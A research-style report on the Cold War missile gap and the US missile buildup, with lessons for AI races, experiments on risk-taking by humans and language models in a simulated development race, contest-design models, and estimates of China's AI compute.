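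Few people at the CIA or in the Air Force had taken the low forecasts seriously. Kaplan explains that they suspected the Army and Navy of protecting their own budgets, and that the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb. Both were fair reasons for doubt, but neither was evidence about missiles. The Army and Navy had no better information than anyone else, and it is hard to say how much of their success was judgement rather than luck.

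### What Eisenhower knew and couldn't say

President Eisenhower was more sceptical than his intelligence agencies. When critics began to speak of a missile gap, he asked an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had happened to the bomber gap. Goodpaster reported that analysts had relied on assumptions about Soviet factories that turned out to be false. Eisenhower had also seen photographs from the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane that had been flying over the Soviet Union since 1956. Outside the intelligence agencies, only a few senior officials knew about the flights, and nobody in Congress did.

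This secrecy made it hard for Eisenhower to answer his critics, especially Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator who had once run the Air Force and hoped to become president. Symington's information came from Thomas Lanphier, a former aide who now worked for Convair, the company that made the Atlas. Lanphier believed that the CIA was hiding Soviet missile tests. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, had this checked. The investigators found nothing to support it and suspected that Lanphier's sources had confused ICBM tests with tests of shorter-range missiles.

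In August 1958 Symington gave Eisenhower a letter saying that the president's advisers were misleading him. Eisenhower replied that Symington's sources could not know everything that people at the top of the agencies knew. Kaplan says Eisenhower meant the U-2 photographs and an American radar in Turkey that tracked Soviet tests, but could not mention either. The reply would have sounded to Symington like an empty assurance.

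Eisenhower kept the flights over the Soviet Union secret even though the Soviet government knew about them and had complained. Openly admitting that American planes were violating Soviet airspace could have caused a diplomatic crisis, and some of his officials hoped for an arms control agreement. He even stopped the flights for 16 months while the argument about missiles was at its height.

Publishing the photographs probably would not have settled the argument, because the U-2 flew over the Soviet Union only 24 times and missed most of the areas where missiles might be. But Eisenhower could have shown that his critics had little evidence for their forecasts. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two suspected missile sites, Plesetsk and Yur'ya. This made the secret flights public but also ended flights over the Soviet Union, so Eisenhower lost his best source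 of new evidence.

Officials made matters worse by changing their method in public. Lyndon Johnson, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, said the defence secretary had told Congress in 1959 that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 a new defence secretary, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap, explaining that the agencies now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to do rather than what it was able to do. The new method was better, but the government looked as if it was hiding a danger when it was correcting an exaggeration. At a closed hearing a week later, Johnson questioned Dulles about why he had changed the "yardstick".

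### Khrushchev, the Gaither report and the 1960 election

Americans outside the government had to rely on leaks, Soviet statements and the opinions of experts. Khrushchev exploited this. In February 1959 he declared that "we have organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles." CIA analysts believed him, and in June 1959 a paper by Inlow and a colleague accepted the claim as fact. They had some reason to believe it. The agencies had noted in 1957 that Soviet announcements of this kind had "generally been based on actual performance or assured capability", and Khrushchev's earlier claim to have tested an ICBM had been true.

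In November 1957 a panel of outside experts, named after its first chairman, Rowan Gaither, gave Eisenhower a secret report on the danger of a surprise attack. The panel warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground, and urged more spending on missiles and shelters. Newspapers soon obtained the report's main points, and Symington campaigned for the government to publish it. According to Kaplan, the panel's members could not have known how little evidence supported the forecasts of Soviet missiles.

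After 1958 the CIA stopped sending the National Intelligence Estimates to contractors, so analysts at the RAND Corporation saw only Air Force figures and did not hear that the Army and Navy disagreed. To check whether their conclusions still held with a smaller Soviet force, they assumed an attack with 150 or 250 missiles. They thought this was cautious, but some agencies were forecasting only 50. One of the analysts, Albert Wohlstetter, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959 that a surprise attack might leave the United States unable to retaliate. His argument persuaded many people in the foreign-policy establishment and made fear of Soviet missiles respectable.

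John F. Kennedy used the missile gap against the Republicans in his 1960 presidential campaign. Day's *Of myths and missiles* shows that he had access to secret intelligence, although people have often excused him by saying he did not. Dulles briefed Kennedy for more than two hours on 23 July 1960, and Soviet missiles were one of the subjects. Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, and Dulles told him to ask the Defense Department. Dulles gave Johnson, Kennedy's running mate, a similar briefing five days later.

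Dulles's letter to Eisenhower about the briefings lists the subjects but no numbers, so it doesn't show exactly what Kennedy heard. Day writes that the CIA was arguing for no more than a dozen Soviet missiles, while the Air Force believed there were hundreds. That is roughly right for the number already deployed, but the forecast that Dulles favoured a week later had 400 in mid-1963. Kennedy could have listened carefully and still concluded that a gap was coming. If he heard that almost all the agencies thought the Soviet Union had only about ten missiles so far, he had less excuse for any claim that it was already ahead.

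### How satellites settled the question

In February 1958 Eisenhower approved Corona, a CIA programme to photograph the Soviet Union from satellites that dropped their film back to Earth. After repeated failures, the first mission to return usable pictures flew in August 1960 and covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. Its pictures were less sharp than the U-2's and showed no missile sites. In December another satellite photographed the missile site at Plesetsk.

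In October 1960 a new Soviet missile exploded at Tyuratam, killing the commander of the Soviet missile forces and many others. Analysts gradually worked out that it was a smaller successor to the SS-6, which weakened their assumption that the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-6 widely. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev wanted the world to believe in a huge force that hardly existed. In June the agencies cut their estimates, though only to between 50 and 100 launchers, and said they could not be certain even of the present number.

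By September analysts could be more definite, as they explained in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Satellites had covered more than half of the areas where missile sites were most likely, and many suspected sites had turned out not to be missile sites. Analysts had positively identified three groups of launchers, all still under construction, and had found a possible fourth. They estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 working launchers.

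The photographs covered half the territory where sites were likely, so they could not prove that the rest was empty. But they did show how long a site took to build. Work at Yur'ya had begun in the autumn of 1959 and would not finish until early 1962, so a site not yet started in 1961 could hardly be ready before 1963. Analysts could therefore forecast from the construction they had seen, with an allowance for what they had missed. A typical site had eight launchers. If the Soviet Union was building six sites and began two more by the end of 1961, it would add 64 launchers to its existing ten, for about 75 by mid-1963. If it was building eight and began four more, it would add 96 to an existing 25, for about 125. The actual number in mid-1963 was 91.

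The Air Force still disagreed. Its head of intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers in mid-1961, partly because he thought Soviet foreign policy was too aggressive for a country with only a few missiles. This reasoning helped Khrushchev's bluff, because it treated his boasts as evidence. Four days after the agencies approved the new estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to spread the idea of a missile gap, reported in *The Washington Post* that the highest estimate of Soviet ICBMs had fallen from about 200 to "well under 50".

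### The British estimates

Between 1957 and 1961, British estimates of Soviet ICBMs were more accurate than American ones, even though analysts in both countries had very similar raw intelligence, some of it possibly identical. Research comparing the estimates attributes the difference to the analysts' differing assumptions and to a degree of conservatism in both intelligence establishments. This supports the view that American analysts were misled more by what they expected Soviet leaders to do than by a lack of evidence.

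But the British had no better method in general. For most of the same period, their estimates of Soviet medium- and intermediate-range missiles were relatively poor. Those were the missiles the Soviet Union had built in large numbers, with 250 to 300 launchers by September 1961, most of them within range of targets in Europe.

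## Whether the missile gap caused the American buildup

The dates don't fit well with the cautionary tale often told about the missile gap, in which the United States built over 1,000 missiles because it feared a Soviet lead that did not exist. The intelligence agencies cut their estimate to roughly the true Soviet number in September 1961, but about nine in ten of the long-range missiles the United States had in early 1965 entered service after mid-1961.

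However, the Minuteman, which made up most of the later missile force, took about two years to go from order to silo. Some of the missiles that appeared in 1963 and 1964 therefore came from decisions officials made while they still believed in the gap.

### What Eisenhower ordered and what Kennedy added

In November 1956, almost a year before Sputnik, the Air Force planned to have four Atlas and four Titan missile squadrons ready by March 1961. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years' Highlights of the USAF Missile Program* describes this as a cut from an earlier plan. In January 1958, after Sputnik, the Defense Department gave emergency priority to Polaris, a missile fired from submerged submarines. The Navy had it at sea in 1960, three years ahead of the original schedule, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Selling a Strategy*. Before the first Atlas was ready in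 1959, the Air Force's schedule had grown to nine Atlas and eleven Titan squadrons of about ten missiles each (Time's *What About the Missile Gap?*). Planners already expected Polaris and Minuteman to replace these as the main force.

Kennedy ordered a faster missile programme ten days after taking office. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, used unspent money to bring Polaris forward by nine or ten months, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *First Hundred Days New Frontier* (1961). In March, Kennedy asked in his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (1961) for ten more Polaris submarines, for a total of 29, and for factories that could build Minutemen twice as fast. He also replaced three planned squadrons of Minutemen on railway cars with three squadrons in silos. According to *Missile Hearings* (1961), each silo squadron would have 50 missiles, and Kennedy dropped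 the last two Titan squadrons.

Time's *Action in the E Ring* described the Minuteman change as 150 additional missiles. The net gain was about 60, because the new missiles replaced railway squadrons that would have held about 90.

The September 1961 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* set out a plan up to 1967. The table shows how many working missiles McNamara expected at the end of June each year.

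| Missile | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 | 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas and Titan | 42 | 126 | 213 | 249 | 249 | 240 | 231 |
| Minuteman | 0 | 0 | 150 | 600 | 750 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Polaris | 80 | 96 | 144 | 288 | 480 | 560 | 656 |
| Total | 122 | 222 | 507 | 1,137 | 1,479 | 1,700 | 1,887 |

The actual force followed this plan fairly closely. President Johnson counted more than 850 land-based missiles and more than 300 Polaris missiles early in 1965, according to Time's *More for Less*.

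These documents also allow an estimate of how much of the plan Kennedy had inherited. Eisenhower's programme had 19 submarines with 16 missiles each. McNamara's 600 Minutemen for 1964 included 150 that Kennedy had added in silos. The other 450 came from Eisenhower's plan, which also included 90 on railway cars.

| Missile | Programme Kennedy inherited | After his March 1961 changes | September 1961 plan for 1967 |
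|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas and Titan | about 267 | 249 | 231 |
| Minuteman | about 540 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Polaris | 304 | 464 | 656 |
| Total | about 1,110 | about 1,310 | 1,887 |

Well over half of the planned force therefore dates from before Kennedy took office. About 200 missiles came from his first months, and nearly 600 from plans that McNamara made as the agencies were abandoning their high estimates. Eisenhower's administration would probably have ordered more in later years, so the inherited total understates what its policy would have produced.

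### How much the gap influenced Eisenhower

Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, but his missile programme still grew during the alarm over it. According to Peter Roman's *Eisenhower and the Missile Gap* (1995), he resisted a crash programme but enlarged his forces under pressure from Congress and his own officials. A declassified memorandum in an archive kept by ICAAD, a human rights group, shows some of that pressure. Eisenhower's defence secretary, Neil McElroy, had already ordered three Polaris submarines before the first test of a complete missile, but people were pressing him to move faster, and one senator wanted 100 submarines.

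Public alarm could thus affect the programme even though the president didn't share it, but it is difficult to say by how much. Sputnik did show that Soviet rockets were powerful enough to reach the United States, and the armed services had reasons to replace bombers with missiles whatever the Soviet Union was doing. In his last budget, *Annual Budget Message to the Congress*, Eisenhower (1961) raised defence spending by US$1.4 billion, partly to continue the Polaris and Minuteman programmes.

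### What Kennedy's officials knew in 1961

Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that by February or March 1961 the two men had concluded that the gap was in America's favour. McNamara told reporters the same, which embarrassed the White House. Yet Kennedy still told Congress in his March message that the United States had not led the world in missile strength. The United States had never had fewer working ICBMs than the Soviet Union. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the first American ICBM was ready in September 1959 and the first Soviet one in January 1960.

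McNamara gave a different reason for the March increases. In a budget review that the State Department has published, he wrote that deterrence depended on how many weapons would survive a Soviet attack, and only very indirectly on how the two sides' missile numbers compared. American bombers stood on about 60 bases, and two-thirds of the bombers were not on alert. He wanted missiles in submarines and silos because they were harder to destroy.

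This reasoning would hold even if the United States were ahead, but it still depended partly on the estimates. The Soviet Union would have needed many more than its four launchers to destroy the bombers on 60 bases. McNamara couldn't know in March that it had only four, when the agencies' estimates were still far too high.

By September he thought the Soviet Union had 25 to 50 launchers and would have 200 to 400 ICBMs by mid-1964. He calculated that the United States would have as many missiles as the Soviets even if the Air Force's worst forecast of about 850 came true. So when he planned the last 600 missiles, he wanted to prevent a future gap, not close an existing one.

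### Why McNamara chose 1,000 Minutemen

Gilpatric recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986) that the Air Force first spoke of several thousand Minutemen and then asked for 2,000, fearing that Polaris was putting the Navy ahead. After months of argument, he and McNamara recommended 1,000. The Air Force also lobbied outside the Defense Department. When Arthur Goldberg, the labour secretary, visited missile sites to settle strikes, officers persuaded him to tell Kennedy that McNamara was wrong, but Kennedy took no notice.

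Kaplan gave a similar account in a panel discussion that the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library published as *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. He said that the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted 2,000 missiles, the bomber command 10,000 and the White House 600. When Kennedy asked McNamara why he had chosen 1,000, McNamara answered, "That's all I can get the Chiefs down to." If the White House did want 600, it wanted to stop at about the number already planned for 1964. Desmond Ball's history *Politics and Force Levels* likewise attributes the size of the force more to political bargaining than to any calculation of need.

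The memorandum to Kennedy gives strategic reasons instead. McNamara rejected a force that could only destroy Soviet cities, because in a war he also wanted to hit the weapons the Soviet Union had not yet fired. His list for 1965 had 1,200 to 1,700 targets. About 800 of them were cities, airfields, air defences, naval bases and nuclear stores, which the United States would have wanted to hit even if the Soviet Union had no long-range missiles. Most of the uncertainty in the total came from the number of missile sites.

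Strategy can therefore explain a large American force without any missile gap, but it doesn't explain why McNamara stopped at 1,000. His calculations suggested that much of the force added little. In the middle case for 1965, his plan and the larger one the services wanted would each destroy 80% of the industrial floor space in the largest Soviet cities. He used this result to reject the services' requests, which would have brought the total to 3,569 missiles by 1967 and cost about US$10 billion more over five years.

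Kennedy's campaign is another possible cause. Christopher Preble, in *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (2004), connects Kennedy's attacks over missiles with his argument that Eisenhower's tight budgets were holding back the economy. On that view, higher defence spending was a campaign promise, and cutting the programme in his first year would have been awkward. But the promise can't account for the exact number of Minutemen, since Kennedy himself seems to have wanted fewer.

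The missile gap may have influenced the buildup even after the false estimate was corrected. Early in 1963 Kennedy repeatedly asked his staff for a history of the gap. Tim Naftali, a historian on the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library panel, suspects Kennedy wanted arguments for buying fewer Minutemen. If so, Kennedy thought the old fear was still helping the Air Force two years after his officials had stopped believing in the gap.

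The false belief in a missile gap probably sped up the American buildup and made it politically harder to cut, but it is less likely to have determined the buildup's final size. Correcting the belief may have held the numbers down, because McNamara used better intelligence to resist the military services' demands. He told Kennedy that the United States would notice a large Soviet buildup in time to respond, and he expanded Minuteman production capacity to more than 60 missiles a month as a hedge. Without satellite intelligence, he would have found it harder to argue for spare factory capacity instead of more missiles.

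### What the 2023 model makes of the case

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States chose a risky strategy during the missile gap because it believed it was weak. They suggest it might not have done so if Soviet leaders had backed up their claims. But Khrushchev couldn't back them up, because the Soviet Union didn't have the missiles he claimed.

Their dates fit 1957 to 1960 better than the years that followed. In their model, a state that learns it is far ahead should slow down. They note that the United States learned in 1961 that it was far ahead but had over 1,000 missiles by 1965. It slowed down only in the sense that it built fewer than the Air Force wanted.

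The word "risk" is also a problem, because in the model it means the danger from skipped precautions. The closest match in the historical record is the haste over testing. McElroy's department called its early Polaris orders a gamble, and McNamara found in 1961 that nobody had systematically measured how reliable American missiles were. The likely result of this haste was a missile that failed to work, but the greater danger came from having the missiles and perhaps using them.

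Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves distinguish races for a new technology from competitions to build more of an existing weapon, whose main risks they see as war and wasted money. Early work on ICBMs was a technology race, but most of the buildup after 1960 was a competition in numbers, so it is weak evidence for a model of how states develop new technology.

### The Gilpatric speech and the Soviet response

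The Soviet Union was actually behind in missiles, and Khrushchev's bluff depended on Americans not knowing it. He told his son that the number of missiles "wasn't so important" as long as Americans believed in Soviet power, according to the Arms Control Association. Naftali thinks Khrushchev bluffed because he feared an attack and had too little money to match the United States.

On 21 October 1961 Gilpatric told a meeting of business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia, that the United States could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. He listed hundreds of bombers and said the missile programme would continue to expand. Time's *Our Real Strength* printed long extracts. Kennedy had read the speech in advance. Gilpatric later said the speech was meant to warn the Soviet Union over Berlin, where Khrushchev was threatening Western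 access, and to persuade America's allies to strengthen their conventional forces.

Two days later the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, replied that the threat did not frighten his country, according to the history blog Weapons and Warfare. Naftali cites Soviet records in which Khrushchev told his colleagues that the Americans would now play the Soviet game, using military strength to force concessions. Naftali argues that Khrushchev responded by pressuring the United States around the world in 1962, which led to the Cuban missile crisis.

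The Soviet Union also had a military reason to send missiles to Cuba. It had few ICBMs but hundreds of shorter-range missiles, which could reach the United States from Cuba. Sending them would have been attractive even if Gilpatric had not spoken, because the shortage of ICBMs was real.

Khrushchev had been aggressive before the speech. Naftali himself says that Khrushchev came to his June 1961 meeting with Kennedy in Vienna looking for a fight. He acknowledges that Khrushchev had many reasons for his actions in 1962, though he considers insecurity the strongest. Nobody can know whether a private message would have gone better. Naftali finds no sign that Kennedy's officials considered one, although the president's brother had a secret channel to Khrushchev.

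The link with the later Soviet buildup is weaker still. The Soviet Union went from 38 launchers in mid-1962 to 91 a year later, but sites took more than two years to build, so work on most of the sites must have begun before Gilpatric spoke. Naftali dates Khrushchev's decision to concentrate on strategic missiles to late 1959. The much larger expansion in the second half of the 1960s came late enough to be a response to Minuteman or to the humiliation over Cuba. Kaplan says the American buildup may have spurred this expansion, but that others think it would have happened anyway.

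Soviet leaders did have some grounds for fear. According to The American Prospect, military and intelligence chiefs briefed Kennedy in July 1961 on plans for a surprise attack on the Soviet Union, and some apparently expected the United States to have enough superiority by late 1963 for one to succeed. In September 1961, McNamara rejected a force designed for such an attack, partly because he thought it might provoke an arms race. Soviet planners could see the missiles but couldn't be sure why he was building them.

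### What carries over to AI

The missile gap is a poor guide to how careful AI developers will be. Missile engineers could be killed by their own rockets, as in the 1960 explosion at Tyuratam, but a failed test did not threaten the rest of the world. The case therefore can't show whether a false belief about a rival's progress would lead a laboratory to release a dangerous system. It shows more clearly how such a belief can help a programme win funding.

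Building the first ICBM also gave no lasting advantage. The Soviet Union tested one before the United States did, but four years later it was far behind. If the first very capable AI does give its owner a lasting advantage, a false alarm could do much more harm than the one in 1958, because a government would have less time to discover the mistake. Buying AI chips is a closer parallel to the missile buildup, since countries accumulate chips over years and being the first to own some gives little advantage.

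McNamara's hedge depended on using satellites to count launch sites while they were still under construction. He could wait because he expected more warning of a Soviet buildup than the 26 months he needed to respond. Spare data-centre capacity could give a government a similar hedge, but only if it could detect a rival's progress early enough, and there may be no such warning if a laboratory keeps a model to itself.

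The political side of the case is easier to apply to AI. By the time American officials knew that the Soviet Union was behind, the Air Force had a programme to defend and Kennedy had won an election partly on the issue. A government that starts a crash AI programme because it fears a rival may likewise be unable to simply stop when the fear turns out to be wrong. It may also have to decide how to reveal that the rival is behind. Khrushchev's response suggests that a weaker side may not back down when its weakness becomes public, though the evidence that Gilpatric's speech pushed him towards Cuba is circumstantial.

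## What players do in experiments when they can see they are behind

All three views of knowledge in a race assume that a side's belief about its position changes how much risk it takes. The missile gap is a poor test of this. Games played for money and sports in which athletes choose their own risks give more direct evidence.

### A race between two imaginary companies

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) describes an online game in which pairs of strangers ran rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately. If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each.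 If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. Each point was worth two pence.

The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round, it had a 20% chance of ending, which gives an average length of nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, including the prize. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30% risk.

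Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The last column of the table follows from the rules for a race of average length. Two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each.

| Maximum risk | Players | Share of Unsafe moves after the first round | Expected points each if both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
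| 10% | 97 | 64% | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 7 |

The researchers preregistered a prediction that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. Players in a 10% group, which the researchers added later, did choose Unsafe more often.

Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. Those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

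The rules help to explain why so many people took risks even when the maximum risk was 90%. Any lead was enough to win, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, so a single Unsafe move beat a rival who always chose Safe. In a nine-round race, that move carried a 10% risk and raised a player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99.

### How much trailing mattered

Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the data for patterns they had not planned to test. They report that players who fell behind chose Unsafe more often, but the effect was modest and depended on the previous round. When both players had chosen Safe in that round, each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about 34%. A player who would choose Unsafe half the time when level would choose it about 57% of the time when one step behind. To fall one step behind, a player has to choose Safe twice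 while the rival chooses Unsafe.

This estimate has a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Leaving out each player's opening move shrinks the estimate and raises the p-value to 0.11. The pattern also reverses after a player's own Unsafe move, when players who were ahead were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. An analysis that ignores these differences finds no clear effect of position. The paper's title overstates these results.

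Being behind could have a larger effect on risk-taking than the results suggest. Players who like taking risks tend to get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the leaders include many risk-takers, which could mask the effect. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their estimates do not isolate cause and effect. An experiment that gave randomly chosen players a head start would separate the effect of being behind from players' existing taste for risk.

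The rival's last move predicted a player's behaviour better than the score did. When a player was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival increased the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 83%, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%.

Both players always saw each other's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and position, and only the maximum risk differed between groups. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that trailing matters, but none that hiding a rival's progress would make players safer. Hiding all this information might stop players from copying an Unsafe rival, but it would also stop them from seeing when a rival plays Safe. Mutual restraint depends on seeing this in Fudenberg and Koh's models. The experiment also doesn't cover misperception, since players always had accurate information.

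The race models also differ from the game in that a disaster leaves every side with nothing, whereas a setback in the game hurt only the winner. The loser kept the points from each round whether or not the winner had a setback. A player who expected to lose therefore had no reason to care how safely the rival won, which is true in the race models only at maximum enmity. People might be more careful if their Unsafe moves could also ruin their rival or a bystander, but this game didn't test that.

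### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the game to seven commercial language models and compared them with the human players. Fernández Domingos and Han also co-wrote this paper, so it is not an independent check on the first study.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, GPT-5.4-nano 54%, and the three Gemini models between 73% and 83%. A model that chose Unsafe about as often as people did didn't necessarily play like them. When Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each population's moves, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. The gap in progress accounted for 14% for people and 44% for GPT-5-nano.

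The effect of trailing also varied. In races among three to five copies of GPT-5-nano, Pham and colleagues sometimes described the company's executive as cautious or bold. The table shows how often the model chose Unsafe when it was leading or tied for the lead and when it was last.

| Description of the executive | Leading | Last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 33% |
| Cautious | 6% | 12% |
| Moderate | 41% | 33% |
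| Bold | 63% | 50% |

The model took more risks when behind if it had no description or a cautious one, and more risks when ahead if its description was moderate or bold. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal arises because copies that often choose Unsafe end up in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano barely responded to position. Without a description, it chose Unsafe 84% of the time when leading and 87% when last.

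It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is not among the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 37% of those that required working out the current state of the race and 22% of those about how a move would change it. In another test, replacing the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q could change how a model played, depending on which letter stood for which move.

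These races didn't hide progress either. Every model saw the full state of the race before each round, and only the other players' moves in that round were secret.

### Athletes who know their rank

Professional weightlifters have more at stake than online volunteers, and their risk-taking is unusually easy to measure because each lifter announces a weight before attempting it. A heavier weight is worth more but harder to lift. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006.

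Weightlifters took more risk when they were just behind the leaders. The same athlete announced a weight about 1.8 kg heavier when in sixth place than when in first, which is half the average increase between attempts. The extra risk shrank below sixth place and disappeared below seventeenth. This fits Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, in which a state that knows it is far behind gains little from taking risks.

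Athletes were also at least 10% more likely to lift a given weight when they were sixth than when they were first. Genakos and Pagliero think pressure, rather than less effort, is the most likely reason, since lifters at the top have the most to gain from trying hard. They conclude that disclosing ranks makes those just behind take more risk and makes leaders perform worse. But a public board showed every attempt and result, so they could compare athletes at different ranks but not the same athletes with and without the board. Usually only the lifter bears the consequences of a failed lift, as was true of setbacks in the online game.

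### Contests that hide the score

Economists have studied theoretically whether the organiser of a research contest should reveal who is ahead. *Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) models two competitors who must each complete two stages to win a prize. The organiser always announces when someone finishes the second stage, but can keep quiet about the first.

Suppose that everyone knows the project is possible, that the second stage is shorter than the first, and that the prize is too small to keep a competitor going once it knows it is behind. If progress is public, both competitors work at full effort until one finishes the first stage, and then the other quits. If progress is secret, neither quits, but both slow down after a period of full effort because each increasingly suspects that its rival has finished the first stage.

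Competitors that reduce their effort work at a fraction of full effort equal to the probability that the rival has reached the second stage, multiplied by how many times faster that stage goes than the first. If a competitor thinks this probability is 30% and the second stage goes twice as fast, it works at 60% of full effort. At that level, its estimate of this probability stops rising, because the chance that the rival moves on each day is offset by the evidence from another day without a winner.

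A laggard therefore works harder if it doesn't know that it is behind. But secrecy also slows down competitors who are actually level. Bimpikis and colleagues argue that the organiser does best by announcing progress at regular intervals and saying nothing in between. They describe the reasoning for this case but don't state a formal result.

News of a rival's success can also encourage a laggard. If nobody knows whether the first stage is possible, a rival that completes it shows that it can be done. A lack of progress is discouraging, and more so if competitors can see that their rivals are stuck too. Bimpikis and colleagues compare public and secret contests with the same expected budget. They prove that if the final prize is large enough to keep a known laggard in the public contest, the secret contest is more likely to produce the invention eventually. When the public contest succeeds,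 it does so sooner.

They also give a real example of how competitors choose when to reveal progress. Netflix offered a prize for improving its film recommendations and let teams post results on a public leaderboard at any time. Most teams waited to post until shortly before the deadline for the annual progress award, so the contest had long silent periods.

Other models reach different conclusions about openness:

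- In Chen and Liu (2024), *Chasing Contests*, a leader has already made one of two necessary breakthroughs and tends to put off costly work. The chaser never gives up earlier when its first breakthrough stays secret than when the organiser announces it.
- *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) finds that total effort always rises when players can see what others have already put in. With typical payoffs, five players who move in turn and see all earlier efforts put in more in total than 24 who choose at the same time.
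- Chen, Knyazev and Chen (2019), in *Information disclosure in dynamic research contests*, find that revealing submissions is the best of the policies they compare when a contest has no fixed end.
- For an organiser who wants a product quickly but can't afford a large enough reward, Khorasani, Körpeoğlu and Krishnan (2024), in *Dynamic Development Contests*, recommend revealing each change in the race at random, with a probability that never falls over time.

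These results concern effort, and the organisers in these models want an invention as soon as possible. A government worried about AI accidents might instead want a laggard to see how far behind it is and give up, since the leader would then have more time for precautions and one fewer project could cause a disaster. Hiding the leader's progress could keep the laggard in the race. The contest models don't include a choice about safety, so they can't show whether a laggard that keeps working because it doesn't know its position would also take fewer precautions.

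## How much AI computing power China has, and how it is estimated

Players in the race experiment saw their rival's exact position in every round, but an American official has to estimate China's, usually starting from its compute. The evidence comes from company accounts, court cases, customs records and news reports, and it leaves large gaps.

### Adding up the sources

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 article by the analyst Aqib Zakaria, puts China's total AI compute at about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Zakaria estimated four sources of compute separately and added them together.

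| Source | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sales data from the sellers' accounts |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | An earlier estimate for 2024 plus a simulation for 2025 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports and production estimates |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Simulation based on known overseas data centres |
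| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | Sum of the above |

Zakaria is most confident in the figure for legal purchases, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and their accounts show roughly what they sell in China. Many of his unit counts come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI chips. The largest group is about 1.5 million H20s. Among Chinese-made chips, Huawei's Ascend line provides over three-quarters of the compute, and nine smaller makers, led by Alibaba's chip unit, provide the rest.

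Zakaria estimated smuggling and remote access with Monte Carlo simulations. The computer picks a value for each unknown from a range the researcher considers plausible, calculates the total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The published range is the middle 90% of the totals. It reflects the researcher's uncertainty given his own assumptions, so the truth can lie outside it if an assumption is wrong. When prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting chips to China, Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

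The range for the total comes from adding the four low ends and the four high ends. This gives a 90% range only if all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the range shrinks to very roughly 2.2 million to 4 million. Some errors should even offset each other, since a chip missing from a Malaysian data centre may be in China, and would then count as smuggled instead of rented.

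### Working back from what Chinese AI needs

In a companion article, ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino started from the work that Chinese AI systems do. He estimated that tasks such as answering users' requests, recommending videos and running surveillance systems need about 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Chips that serve users sit idle part of the time, for instance at night, so he assumed they work 55% of the time, which implies about 431,000 H100e installed.

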